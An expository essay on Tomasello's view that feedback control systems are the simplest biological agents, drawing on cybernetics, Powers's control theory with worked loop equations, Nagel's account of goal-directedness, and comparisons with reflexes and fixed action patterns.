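# Feedback-controlled goal pursuit as the minimal form of biological agency

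## The claim that the simplest agents are feedback control systems

In psychology and philosophy, agency is the capacity of an individual to direct its own behaviour. Researchers disagree about which are the simplest living things that have it. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that the simplest psychological agents are feedback control systems, and that early vertebrates were the first of these agents on the evolutionary line leading to humans. A feedback control system compares the perceived value of a variable with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. On Tomasello's account, an animal perceives its situation, compares it with a goal, and acts to bring the two closer together.

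The claim concerns how behaviour is organized and has little to do with how complex it is. Spinuzzi (2023), in *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency*, quotes Tomasello's definition, from the book's second page, of agency as a matter of how organisms do things rather than what they do. Tomasello's opening example, which he repeated to the physicist Sean Carroll in a podcast interview, is a squirrel with a nut. Squirrels everywhere hide nuts for the winter, so the habit itself evolved. But evolution cannot have settled where this squirrel should put this nut in this particular landscape. The squirrel has to look around and decide, and its agency lies in doing so. Simple behaviour could therefore show agency even where more elaborate behaviour does not.

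The goals themselves may be entirely inherited. The blog post *Free Will, Agency, and Evolution* (emptywheel, 2023), which discusses the book, quotes a passage in which Tomasello grants that evolution supplied many or most of them. The individual adds control over how it pursues them, through "informed decision-making and behavioral self-monitoring".

### Goal, perception and comparison

Tomasello divides a feedback control system into three parts, which Spinuzzi lists from page 19 of the book: a reference value, a sensing device, and a device that compares the two and so produces a decision about what to do. In an animal, the reference value is the goal and the sensing device is perception. Engineers call the comparing device the comparator, and they call the difference between reference value and perception the error. When the error is zero, the right decision may be to do nothing.

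The scheme comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals. Tomasello explained it to Carroll with a fan and a thermostat. Someone who feels hot has to switch a fan on and later off, so the person does all the sensing and judging. A thermostat has a thermometer and a set temperature, and it starts and stops the cooling by itself. His eleven-year-old daughter applied the same idea to traffic lights. She said that a light on a timer is a dumb machine, and that a cleverer one would use a camera to find the longest queue and turn green for it. Tomasello thinks that any machine able to act autonomously and intelligently must have this structure. If he is right, feedback control is necessary for agency, though it may not be sufficient.

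His usual example at this level is a lizard that hunts insects. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, a second post on the book, applies his terms to two videos. In one, a keeper throws a cricket into a pet lizard's cage. The lizard sees the cricket, takes a few steps, pauses, charges and eats it. When it misses the next cricket, it chases the insect in short bursts until it catches it. In the other video, a frilled lizard comes down from a tree, catches an insect and is chewing it when it sees a python. It stops eating, spreads its frill, then sprints away and escapes up a tree.

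This example has all three parts. The lizard's goal is to have food in its mouth. It perceives a cricket some distance away, which does not match the goal, so it charges. When it misses, the cricket is somewhere else and the mismatch remains, so the lizard sets off again from its new position. The loop is closed because the effects of one action return as input and shape the next. A timer-driven traffic light, by contrast, runs in an open loop because it changes on schedule however long the queue grows.

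When the python appears, another inherited goal, avoiding predators, takes over. This goal required no action while no predator was nearby, but now there is a large error and the lizard flees. Tomasello describes such goals as "perceptually imagined situations", a phrase Spinuzzi quotes, and holds that an agent attends to situations rather than to objects as such. The lizard attends to the python as a danger and to the cricket as an opportunity.

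The videos illustrate the idea but do little to prove it. One is heavily edited, and a sceptic could describe the same footage without mentioning goals, by saying that crickets trigger charging and snakes trigger running. To choose between the two descriptions, a researcher has to put lizards in situations that neither they nor their ancestors have faced and see what they do.

### Stimulus-driven behaviour and the limits of natural selection

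Tomasello reserves the sceptic's description for animals that don't qualify as agents. In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, Tomasello (2024) calls such behaviour reflexive or stimulus-driven, meaning that a stimulus triggers it without regard to any goal. This is enough where a particular stimulus arrives predictably and always needs the same response, because natural selection can then link the two permanently. His human examples are breathing and swallowing. In the interview with Carroll, he added blinking when a small object approaches the eye, which he was happy to describe in terms of stimulus and response.

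He was not willing to extend that language much further. Tomasello sees an animal as perceiving a mismatch with its goal and acting to remove it, whereas a behaviourist sees a stimulus causing a response. On his account, causation runs in a circle, from perception to action and back to perception. Nobody can observe a goal directly, so he proposes flexibility as the behavioural sign of one. In a passage that emptywheel quotes from page 27, scientists infer agency when an organism "acts flexibly toward its goal even in novel contexts". A fixed one-to-one mapping from perception to action cannot produce this flexibility. The animal must be able to act or hold back, depending on how it assesses the situation from moment to moment.

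Tomasello argues that feedback control evolved because natural selection cannot prepare animals for every situation. He gave Carroll the example of a watering hole. An animal cannot inherit instructions for where to find water, because the location depends on where it is born and watering holes move. Selection can, however, favour an animal that is able to learn where its water is and decide when and how to go there. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) argues more generally that some organisms evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions and monitor how their actions are going. The animal inherits the ability to decide but makes each decision itself. Insects, for example, dart about unpredictably, so a lizard that could only repeat one movement in one direction would starve.

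Decisions can even precede genetic change. In the same interview, Tomasello imagined that something wipes out the insects on the ground, leaving only those in the trees. Some lizards climb after them and survive. Long claws then become an advantage, and selection lengthens the claws of a population whose behaviour had already changed.

This explains well why feedback control would be useful, but it is a much weaker guide to which organisms have it, because nearly all organisms face unpredictable conditions. A bacterium, for example, cannot inherit information about where sugar will be.

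### What the first stage has and what it lacks

Tomasello calls the first stage goal-directed agency. It has one tier, on which perception and action serve a goal. Tomasello considers that tier sufficient for a go/no-go decision, which is whether to carry out one action now. This stage lacks the executive tier needed for an either/or decision. On that tier, which supervises the first, an animal could imagine two courses of action, compare their likely results and suppress the worse one before moving. An animal with a single tier can inhibit its behaviour only by a global "freeze" that stops whatever it is doing.

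This gives a more exact reading of the frilled lizard's behavior. When the python appears, the lizard stops eating (the freeze), then makes a new go/no-go decision and runs. On this account, it never weighs finishing the meal against the risk of being eaten. Tomasello contrasts the lizard with a squirrel, in an example that emptywheel reports. The squirrel is on a branch and has spotted a nut on a lower one. It can jump, or go back to the trunk and climb down. It looks at the nut, the trunk, and the nut again, and Tomasello takes it to be comparing the two routes before choosing one.

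The distinction is hard to observe, since a series of go/no-go decisions can look like choosing. When the keeper throws in many crickets, the lizard singles out one, but it may have charged because that cricket caught its eye, without comparing it to the others. Tomasello makes this argument in detail about human infants, whom he regards as goal-directed agents in the same sense until they are about nine months old. In an experiment that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom published in 2007, six-month-olds saw two stuffed animals, one of which had behaved more nicely than the other, and tended to reach for the nicer one. Although this seems to be a preference between two options, the infants may have grown attracted to the nicer animal while they watched it, and then reached for it on sight without considering the other.

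A better test strongly tempts the subject to choose the wrong option. Eight-month-olds who see a toy disappear under a single cloth quickly lift the cloth and take the toy, which requires only a go/no-go decision. With two cloths, if the infant has already found the toy under cloth A and then sees an experimenter put it under cloth B, the infant will often still search under A. Infants reliably get this right only at around eleven months. Until about the same age, they reach straight for a toy behind a transparent barrier and hit the barrier, even after several failures, instead of reaching around it.

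A rival explanation is that infants do compare the options but cannot hold back the stronger impulse. Tomasello concedes that this is not altogether wrong, but replies that choosing one option involves inhibiting the other, so the lack of an executive tier explains the absence of both abilities. His reply is reasonable, though it means these tasks cannot show that comparison in particular is missing. It also gives the theory a testable prediction. If lizards have only one tier, they should fail, as young infants do, whenever success depends on setting aside a salient option in favour of a less salient one.

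The first of the later stages is intentional agency, which appears in the first mammals and adds an executive tier. The second is rational or metacognitive agency, which appears in the first great apes and adds another tier that monitors the executive one. The third is shared agency, which appears in early humans and in which individuals pursue joint goals under common norms.

Early vertebrates are not available for experiments, so living species stand in for them, with lizards representing the first land vertebrates, squirrels the first mammals and chimpanzees the first great apes. Lizards match the earliest stage only loosely, because Tomasello dates goal-directed agency to the first vertebrates, which were fish, and lizards represent the much later animals that came ashore. He acknowledged to Carroll that there is not much research on fish, said that lizards "clearly have goals", and declined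 to say when the first goal appeared. The anthropologist Alexander Kozintsev (2024) makes the same objection in *Вверх по ступеням агентности* ("Up the Staircase of Agency"), a review of the book. He writes that the stages are landmarks separated by enormous stretches of time, and that the scheme, though elegant, remains only a scheme without an account of fish and amphibians.

### The thermostat and the worm

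A more basic difficulty is that the account may count some machines as agents. Tomasello names thermostats and self-driving cars as the computational model for agency, because they "pursue and maintain reference values in dynamically changing circumstances". A model of agency need not itself be an agent. Still, a thermostat has everything on the page 19 list (a reference value, a sensor and a comparator), so anyone who denies that it is an agent has to name something it lacks. The fuller definition mentions informed decisions and self-monitoring. But a thermostat switches the cooling on or leaves it off according to the current temperature, which has the form of a go/no-go decision, and it keeps measuring the temperature while the cooling runs. The fuller definition therefore excludes thermostats only if "informed" and "monitoring" mean more than they do in the description of the feedback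 loop.

The same problem arises inside the animal. Tomasello told Carroll that the regulation of body temperature also has this structure, with a set point and corrective responses when the body gets too hot or too cold. But few people would say that an animal exercises agency when it shivers. Tomasello has since written about machines directly, and in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) he recommends biological agents and their evolution as a source of ideas for artificial intelligence.

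*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a nematode about one millimetre long with 302 neurons, whose connections biologists have mapped. It lives in decaying organic matter and eats bacteria. Tomasello classes it as an "animate actor", which is driven by stimuli and has no agency. According to emptywheel, his reason is that it is hard to imagine a worm with so few neurons having a goal, let alone pursuing one flexibly. Kozintsev also reads Tomasello's book as saying that nematodes set no goals, make no decisions and lack even rudimentary agency, although ants and bees, which are not on the evolutionary line leading to humans, show the beginnings of it. Tomasello sounded less sure in conversation with Carroll. He said that organisms without a nervous system probably have no goals, but added that he was speculating, and he said he did not know about insects and octopuses.

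Counting neurons is an odd argument in a theory that defines agency by organization, since a thermostat controls temperature by feedback and has no neurons. Even in emptywheel's brief description, the worm's behaviour has at least the outline of a feedback loop, because the worm moves when it finds no bacteria and when it meets something noxious. Experiments on worms would have to determine whether the animal contains a comparator or only a handful of triggers.

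If a goal, a perception and a comparison are enough for agency, the thermostat is an agent, and the worm may well be one too. If they are not enough, agency must also require something that a lizard has and that both the worm and the thermostat lack. That requirement cannot be the feedback loop, since the thermostat already has one.

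## How a feedback loop brings a perception to its goal

A little algebra shows what a feedback loop contributes by itself, whether it runs in a thermostat or in a lizard. Let p be the perceived value of a variable and r its reference value. Let o be the effect of the system's own output on the variable, and d the disturbance, which is the effect of everything else. In the simplest case the two effects add up, and the output is proportional to the error:

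p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

The factor G is the gain, the amount of output that each unit of error produces. Since p depends on o and o depends on p, both equations have to hold at once. Putting the second into the first gives p = G(r − p) + d, and solving for p gives the value at which the loop comes to rest:

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

If r = 10 and G = 9, then p is 90/10, or 9, without a disturbance. The remaining error of 1 produces the output of 9 that holds p there. A disturbance of −6 lowers p to 84/10, or 8.4. The error grows to 1.6, which raises the output from 9 to 14.4, and this increase cancels most of the disturbance. An open-loop system with a fixed output of 9 would also hold p at 9 without a disturbance, but the same disturbance would lower p by 6, to 3, instead of by 0.6.

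A feedback loop corrects for disturbances without measuring them. A thermostat senses only the temperature of the room, but it makes up for heat lost through an open window or a cold wall. An open-loop system can match this only if its designer knows the disturbances in advance. *Feedback is central to agency*, a post on an online forum, gives the example of a self-driving car. A programmer who knows the exact route can fix every turn beforehand if the road is empty, but the car needs sensors once it shares the road with vehicles whose positions are unknown.

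### Gain, integral control and delay

In this loop p stops short of r, because without some error there would be no output. A higher gain makes the shortfall smaller. With G = 99, p is 9.9 without the disturbance and 9.84 with it. Integral control removes the shortfall. The error determines how fast the output changes, so the output keeps rising while p is too low and can settle only when the error is zero. In the example, p returns to exactly 10 and the output settles at 16. Swimming bacteria use integral control in their chemical sensing.

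High gain can make a loop unstable when information travels slowly. Suppose the output at each step depends on the perception one step earlier. With G = 9, r = 10 and no disturbance, a system that starts at p = 0 has an error of 10 and an output of 90, which moves p to 90. The error is now −80, so the next output is −720. Because each output is based on an error that has already changed, the swings in p grow ninefold at every step.

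Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, analysed loops of this kind. A physicist and engineer by training, he spent about thirty years applying control theory to behaviour, and the book collects his papers. In one from 1978 he showed that a stepwise loop with high gain can still settle if, at each step, the output moves only a fraction K of the way to its newly computed value. The best fraction is 1/(1 + G), and at twice that fraction the loop swings back and forth for ever. In the example these values are 0.1 and 0.2, and p develops as follows:

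| K | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 8.4 | slow approach to 9 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 in one step |
| 0.15 | 0 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | shrinking swings around 9 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | endless oscillation |
| 0.25 | 0 | 22.5 | −11.3 | 39.4 | −36.6 | growing oscillation |

The higher the gain, the smaller K must be. A system with slow senses or muscles must therefore correct gently or have larger errors.

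### Purpose as control by error

Something similar seems to happen in people with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described how such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. They compared this with a machine that steers toward a moving light and overshoots further at each turn, and they suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They argued by analogy, since they had not measured gain or delay in any patient.

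According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues grew out of Wiener's wartime work with Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, which forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Its larger aim was to make purpose respectable in science again, after it had been discredited for seeming to require a future state to cause a present one. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement tends toward no final condition. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the error, which exists in the present, so nothing has to act backward in time.

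They put a snake's strike at a frog in a separate class because the strike ends before the snake's eyes could correct it. Yet they also held that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, and the snake presumably gets these before it strikes. They did not settle how often the signals have to arrive. Tomasello's lizard falls between the snake and the torpedo, since it may be unable to correct a short burst toward the cricket but can look again before the next one.

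In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram replaced the reflex arc, which leads from stimulus to response, with the feedback loop as a general unit of behaviour. They called it the TOTE unit, for test, operate, test, exit. Someone hammering a nail tests whether the head sticks out, strikes if it does, tests again, and stops when the head is flush with the wood. Striking consists of two smaller TOTE units, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down. The test has the form of Tomasello's go/no-go decision.

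A TOTE unit stops when it reaches its goal, but Powers, in a 1973 *Science* paper, treated continuous control as the basic case. A good control system keeps its variable so close to the reference value that an observer sees little happening. It appears to work toward a goal only when it is slow or a large disturbance has just overwhelmed it. On this view, a lizard chasing a cricket and a mammal keeping its temperature steady differ mainly in how large the error gets and how long it lasts.

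### Controlling perceptions by varying movements

Powers's best-known claim is that organisms control what they perceive, not how they move. This is because the output has to vary to keep the perception steady. In the worked example, when the disturbance set in, p changed by 0.6 while the output changed by 5.4.

Powers gives the example of a rat trained to press a lever when a light comes on. If the rat is to the left of the lever it moves right, and if it is to the right it moves left. It lifts a paw that is beside the lever and pushes down with a paw that is on top of it. The same light precedes opposite movements, yet the lever goes down each time. A behaviourist could say that the rat's starting position adds cues that modify its response to the light. Powers replied that such cues would have to steer tiring muscles very precisely, and that no experimenter had ever identified them all.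 Such cues also could not explain why an animal succeeds in a new situation, where it has had no chance to learn them. Tomasello relies on the same observation when he treats flexibility in new situations as the sign of a goal.

Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, supports the claim with an argument from the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. A trained runner's steps look identical, but the nervous system can't be sending identical commands to the muscles. Outside forces on the legs differ from one step to the next, so ten identical commands would produce ten different and clumsy steps. The steps are alike because the nervous system keeps correcting them using feedback from the senses.

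Powers thought that the early cyberneticists had obscured this point with a diagram. In Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948), an arrow labelled "input" enters the comparator from outside. The arrow represents the reference value, but psychologists naturally took it for a stimulus. Engineers draw the reference value as an input because people set it for machines, but in an animal it comes from within. Yin goes further and calls the early cybernetic models fatally flawed, including the one Rosenblueth and colleagues published in 1943. This is rather harsh, because they had already observed that a person reaching for a glass selects a purpose and not a set of muscle contractions.

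Behaviourists saw little new in this. William Baum wrote to *Science* that B. F. Skinner had long ago grouped movements by their common effect, so that any movement that depresses the lever counts as a lever press. He was right, but the loop equations also predict how much an animal will do. Suppose a rat gets one food pellet for every 10 presses and settles at 20 presses, or 2 pellets, a minute. If Powers is right that the rat controls its rate of feeding, it should press 40 times a minute when each pellet requires 20 presses. If each pellet still requires 10 presses but the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat should drop to 10 presses a minute, and with two free pellets it should stop pressing. Powers thought these predictions were consistent with known results, though he allowed that on extreme schedules the effort itself becomes a disturbance.

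### Testing for the controlled variable

An observer may easily overlook a controlled variable because it hardly changes. Powers proposed a test for identifying it. The researcher guesses which variable the animal controls, applies a mild disturbance, and calculates how far the variable would move if the animal did nothing. If it moves much less, the guess was good. The researcher can then try slightly different definitions of the variable to find the one that the disturbance affects least. Finally, the researcher blocks the animal's perception of the variable, which should end the control.

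In his illustration, a soldier stands at attention with his arms straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift an arm by about 30 degrees, but the arm moves by only 1 degree, so its position is probably a controlled variable. The soldier then receives an order to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it moves steadily across the sky. The angle between the arm and the line of sight to the helicopter now stays nearly constant, even when the pilot alters course.

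The soldier seems to have two loops in conflict, one that holds the arm still and another that moves it. Powers resolved this apparent conflict by arranging the loops in a hierarchy. The higher loop controls the pointing direction by setting the reference value of the lower loop, which controls the arm's position, rather than by producing force itself. As the helicopter moves, the higher loop changes the reference position and the lower loop moves the arm to match. We can explain why a person does something by looking one level up in such a hierarchy, and how they do it by looking one level down.

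Another psychologist, Hayne Reese, complained that the model does not explain where reference values come from. Powers acknowledged that the hierarchy only explains the reference values at one level by appealing to the level above, so Reese's question still applies to the top level. Powers placed inherited reference values for biologically important variables there, an idea similar to Tomasello's view that evolution supplies many of an animal's goals.

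The best evidence in Powers's papers comes from a tracking task. A practised subject uses a handle to keep a short bar of light, the cursor, level with a row of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer sets the cursor's position by adding a slowly varying random number, the disturbance, to the handle's position. The subject can perceive the disturbance only through the cursor. In one-minute runs, the cursor strayed from its reference position by no more than about 2 per cent of the full scale. The hand moved almost exactly opposite to the disturbance, and the correlation between the two was usually above 0.99 in magnitude. The cursor's correlation with either of them was usually below 0.1.

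The loop equations explain the high correlation, because o is close to r − d when the gain is large, but they do not explain the low one. In a simple proportional loop, p would contain a scaled-down copy of the disturbance and so correlate with it perfectly. Powers noted, however, that his data suggested an output that accumulates the error over time, as in integral control. In such a loop, the error corresponds to the hand's velocity rather than its position, and over a long run velocity and position are uncorrelated. An experimenter looking for the stimulus that best predicts the response would therefore discard the cursor, even though the disturbance can affect the hand only through the cursor.

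In another version, the computer changed how strongly the handle affected the cursor at different points on the screen. Subjects hardly noticed, but the curve relating their hand movements to the disturbance changed to match. The curve is therefore a property of the handle, even though it looks like a law of human behaviour.

These figures are typical for practised subjects, and Powers did not report how many people he tested. The task calls for control, so the results do not show how much ordinary behaviour works this way. "Move the hand at a speed proportional to the cursor's distance from the dots" is a stimulus-response rule, and such a rule becomes a control loop when the response affects the stimulus. But this rule makes the dots the target, so it does not explain how subjects could hold the cursor equally well at another height they chose.

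Subjects could even choose what to control. The screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance, and one handle moved two of them up and the other two down. A subject could hold any one cursor still, or keep two level with each other while both wandered over the screen. The apparatus was the same in every case, so the difference in what was controlled must have come from the subject. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard made the subject lose control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

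### Marbles, governors and explicit reference values

A marble in a bowl also returns to a particular place after a push. The equations alone do not distinguish it from a control system, because a steady push moves the marble less far in a steep bowl than in a shallow one, much as a disturbance has less effect in a loop with higher gain. Powers's test does distinguish them, because the marble moves exactly as far as gravity and the curve of the bowl predict. In the soldier's arm, both gravity and the muscles resist the force. If the arm hung loose like a pendulum, the force would lift it by 30 degrees against gravity alone, so only the further resistance of the muscles counts as control.

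Rosenblueth and colleagues would exclude the marble because it rolls back with energy from the push. In their scheme, only active behaviour can be purposeful, and behaviour is active only if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and passive otherwise.

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel looked instead at how the parts of a system relate to each other. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, summarizes Nagel's three conditions for goal-directedness. Plasticity means the system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence means the system adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. One of Nagel's examples is the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. The marble arguably has both properties, so Nagel added a third condition, independence, which Okasha finds somewhat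 obscure.

Tugby's *Teleology* explains the third condition with Nagel's example of Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When it speeds up, the arms swing outward and narrow the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If a mechanic disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position. The two depend on each other only because somebody has linked them. For the marble, the laws of motion fix both the displacing force and the restoring force, and nobody can disconnect one from the other.

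Tugby also considers counting the marble as goal-directed to a low degree, since it returns to the bottom only from places inside the bowl. In a passage reproduced in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalls that physicists before Newton thought falling bodies were goal-directed, and he leaves open whether the same system may count as goal-directed from one perspective and not from another.

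The governor meets all three of Nagel's conditions, but it has no separate comparator. The speed to which the engine returns depends on the weights, the length of the arms and the linkage to the valve. No part of the governor represents that speed or subtracts the actual speed from it. The device in the worked example can also work without a comparator. With r = 10 and G = 9, the rule o = G(r − p) is equivalent to o = 90 − 9p. A device that follows the second form outputs 90 when p is zero and 9 less for every unit of p. It behaves exactly like a device that follows the first form, but it never computes a difference from 10. Its reference value is implicit in the mechanism, whereas a device with a signal for 10 and a comparator has an explicit one.

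Powers deliberately avoids this question in his 1978 analysis. He defines the reference value from outside, as the value the variable takes when there is no disturbance, so he assumes nothing about an inner comparator. (In the example this gives 9 rather than 10, but the two figures converge as the gain rises.) Tomasello seems to need more than this definition, since he lists the reference value and the comparing device as separate parts and describes goals as situations the animal imagines.

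With an explicit reference value, a higher loop can give a lower one a new target by changing a single signal, as happens with the soldier's arm. An animal that holds the same variable at different values at different times would therefore be good evidence for an explicit reference value. This evidence isn't conclusive, because something could also change the constant 90 in the implicit device, which would then act as a reference signal. To settle the question, a researcher has to find out how the nervous system is built.

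Some biologists think something other than feedback makes an end state a goal. Ernst Mayr, whose views Okasha reviews, held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it and encodes its goal. He thought feedback only makes the process more precise. Nagel objected that people recognize goal-directed behaviour without ever seeing a program. Okasha answers that how people recognize goal-directedness is a separate question from what it consists in. The same distinction applies to reference values, because a disturbance test can show that an animal controls a variable without showing what inside the animal makes the reference value a goal.

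### Absent goals and multiple goals

In *Thoughts on Teleology*, an article from the late 1950s, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for the cybernetic definition of purpose. One is that the object of a goal may be absent. A cat crouching in front of an empty mouse hole seems to be waiting for a mouse. Rosenblueth and colleagues required signals from the goal, but there is no mouse to send them, and no distance between cat and mouse to serve as the error.

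The other difficulty is that behaviour that achieves one result usually achieves several. A torpedo that closes in on a ship also closes in on the ship's cargo and on the patch of sea where the ship is. All of these are final conditions of its movement, and the definition does not determine which one is the goal.

Nagel's conditions help with both, because they concern what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it does now. Tugby describes a goal on this account as a state that the system is in or could reach under certain conditions. The cat meets Nagel's conditions if it would catch a mouse that appeared and would adjust its pounce to the mouse's movements. Changing the circumstances can also show which of two goals a system has when the two normally coincide. If the ship sails on and the torpedo follows it, the torpedo's goal was not the patch of sea.

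Okasha discusses a biological case of the same kind, used earlier by the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day, which changes the light and other conditions around them. Experiments with artificial light can show that the plankton respond to light, although the behaviour probably benefits them in another way, such as by helping them avoid predators. Powers's test for the controlled variable follows the same logic.

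The method fails when two results always occur together. If cargo is bolted to a ship's deck, no manoeuvre separates the two, so a researcher cannot tell from a torpedo's behaviour whether it is pursuing the ship or the cargo. A sensor that responds only to the hull would show that it is pursuing the ship, but the researcher would have to look inside the torpedo to find it.

Impossible goals are harder for Nagel's account to explain. A person searching for a unicorn will not find one under any conditions, so no reachable state can define the goal. An explicit reference value avoids this problem. The searcher compares what he sees with an idea of a unicorn, and the error persists because nothing matches. The same explanation can apply to the waiting cat if it controls the sight of a mouse rather than its distance from one. This solution does not work for a system like the governor, whose reference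 value is only implicit. It also means that purpose is no longer defined by behaviour alone, since a defender has to explain what makes a state of the cat's brain stand for a mouse.

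## How goal pursuit differs from reflexes and fixed movements

A reflex is a fast, involuntary response that a particular kind of stimulus evokes through a fixed nerve pathway. For example, a tap below the kneecap makes the lower leg kick, and a bright light makes the pupils shrink. Tomasello counts reflexes as stimulus-driven behaviour, but some of the best-known reflexes are feedback loops, so running in a closed loop is not enough to distinguish goal pursuit from a reflex.

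### Reflexes that correct errors

The knee jerk comes from the stretch reflex, which resists changes in a muscle's length. When the muscle lengthens, sense organs inside it fire faster and excite the nerve cells that make it contract. As it shortens, the signals weaken. If a standing person's knee starts to buckle, the thigh muscle stretches and the reflex helps straighten the leg. A doctor's knee-jerk test doesn't show this corrective function, because the stretch caused by the hammer is over before the muscle contracts, leaving nothing to correct.

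The pupil reflex likewise reduces the light that triggers it. In the 1950s the neurologist Lawrence Stark and his colleagues demonstrated this feedback loop by interfering with it. They opened the loop with a narrow beam that passed through the centre of the pupil at any size, so the pupil's movements no longer changed how much light reached the retina. They raised the loop's gain by aiming a beam at the pupil's edge, where a slight constriction shut the light out and a slight widening let it back in. The pupil then oscillated, as expected of a loop with high gain and a delay.

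Other reflexes run in an open loop. A sneeze, once begun, runs its course whether or not it clears the nose. The stretch reflex, by contrast, has a reference value, which the brain can adjust by changing the length at which the muscle's sense organs respond. It fits easily into Powers's hierarchy as a low-level loop that holds a muscle at whatever length a higher loop sets.

The American philosopher John Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), objected to the open-loop picture half a century before cybernetics. Psychologists of his day divided behaviour into reflex arcs, each leading from a sensation to a movement. In their stock example, a child sees a candle, reaches for it, gets burned and pulls back. They treated the light as the stimulus for reaching and the burn as the stimulus for withdrawing. Dewey replied that the episode begins with looking, which already involves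 moving the head and eyes. The child keeps looking during the reach, and if the eyes wander, the arm turns to something else. Because of the burn, the child sees the candle the next time as a light that hurts. Dewey concluded that behaviour forms "a circuit, not an arc".

Dewey's second example is a sudden loud noise, which is a different experience for someone reading, someone hunting, and someone keeping watch alone in the dark. What the person was already doing therefore helps to determine the stimulus. A person who runs away does so to get rid of the sound, and the sound has to persist in experience to keep the person running. A control theorist would draw this as a loop, although Dewey's account had no reference value or comparator.

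Dong and Chen (2022) note in *Deweyan Reflex Arc* that cognitive scientists still frequently use Dewey's article, but the article doesn't supply a boundary between reflexes and goal pursuit. Dewey allowed that an orderly series of acts leading to an end also occurs in a hen settling on her eggs, a plant producing seed, and even a harvesting machine. He thought the child in his example differed because of uncertainty. Bright lights have sometimes burned the child and sometimes led to food, so the child has to find out what sort of light this one is to know whether to reach or hold back. This is very close to Tomasello's go/no-go decision.

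### Fixed movements with steering on top

Many animals also perform inherited movements that are longer and more elaborate than reflexes but just as stereotyped. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour under natural conditions, call them fixed action patterns. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen published the classic study, on the greylag goose, in 1938. When a nesting goose sees an egg outside the nest, she stretches out her neck, puts her bill over the far side of the egg and rolls it back toward her breast. An egg rolls unevenly, so she also moves her bill from side to side to stop it from slipping away.

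Lorenz and Tinbergen sometimes took the egg away after a goose had begun pulling it back to her nest. She kept drawing her bill toward the nest, but the sideways movements stopped. Egg retrieval therefore combines an open-loop pull, which continues without feedback from the egg once it has started, with closed-loop sideways steering, which depends on the touch of the egg.

Egg retrieval may have a goal even though a single empty pull does not appear to pursue one. Once the egg has slipped away, nothing the goose does during that pull can bring it closer. But if she reaches the nest, notices that the egg is still outside and stretches out her neck again, the failure of one pull has led to the next. Each pull looks like a fixed movement, but over ten minutes the goose may keep trying until the egg is back.

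In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts and frogs 180 degrees in their sockets, which reversed up and down as well as front and back in their vision. The animals then struck downward at a lure held above them and turned toward the rear when it was in front. They did not learn to correct their aim for as long as Sperry tested them. People who wear goggles that invert the visual scene, by contrast, usually learn to reach accurately within days.

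The fact that failure has no effect on the frog's strike does not prove that the strike is purely stimulus-driven, because a feedback system with a reversed sensor would also fail. A thermostat with crossed wires heats a warm room further because every correction has the wrong sign. This is positive feedback, and a control system that cannot change the sign of its response cannot stop the error from growing. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, cites work by Sperry on fish, amphibians and rodents among apparent examples of this runaway behaviour. He considers such examples weak evidence about ordinary actions because they involved reflexive responses and animals that the experimenters had physically altered. Sperry's results show that a newt's aim depends on an inherited map from places on the retina to movements, and that missing the prey does not change the map,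 but they do not establish whether the newt was pursuing a goal.

### Actions too fast to correct

Some reflexes are closed loops, and some apparent actions are open loops. A hunting chameleon turns both eyes toward an insect and then shoots out its tongue, which typically reaches the prey in less than a tenth of a second, too fast for vision to guide it. In 1977 Lindesay Harkness placed lenses in front of chameleons' eyes to test how they judge distance. The lenses changed how the eyes had to focus, and the tongue overshot or fell short accordingly. The chameleon evidently sets the distance before it shoots and cannot correct an error while the tongue is moving.

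A person throwing a dart also cannot correct its path once it has left the hand. The eyes cannot correct a jump from one word to the next, because the jump ends before new visual information could alter it. Requiring correction during every movement would exclude both the dart throw and the chameleon's shot from goal pursuit, which would be strange because the chameleon tracks its prey and holds its tongue back until the insect is within range.

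A better requirement is that the result of one attempt can affect the next. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not specify how often signals from the goal must arrive, and the chameleon example suggests that once per attempt can be enough. Powers analysed a stepwise loop of this kind, in which each tongue shot would be one step. The animal cannot compensate for anything that happens within a step, so an insect that jumps during the shot can escape.

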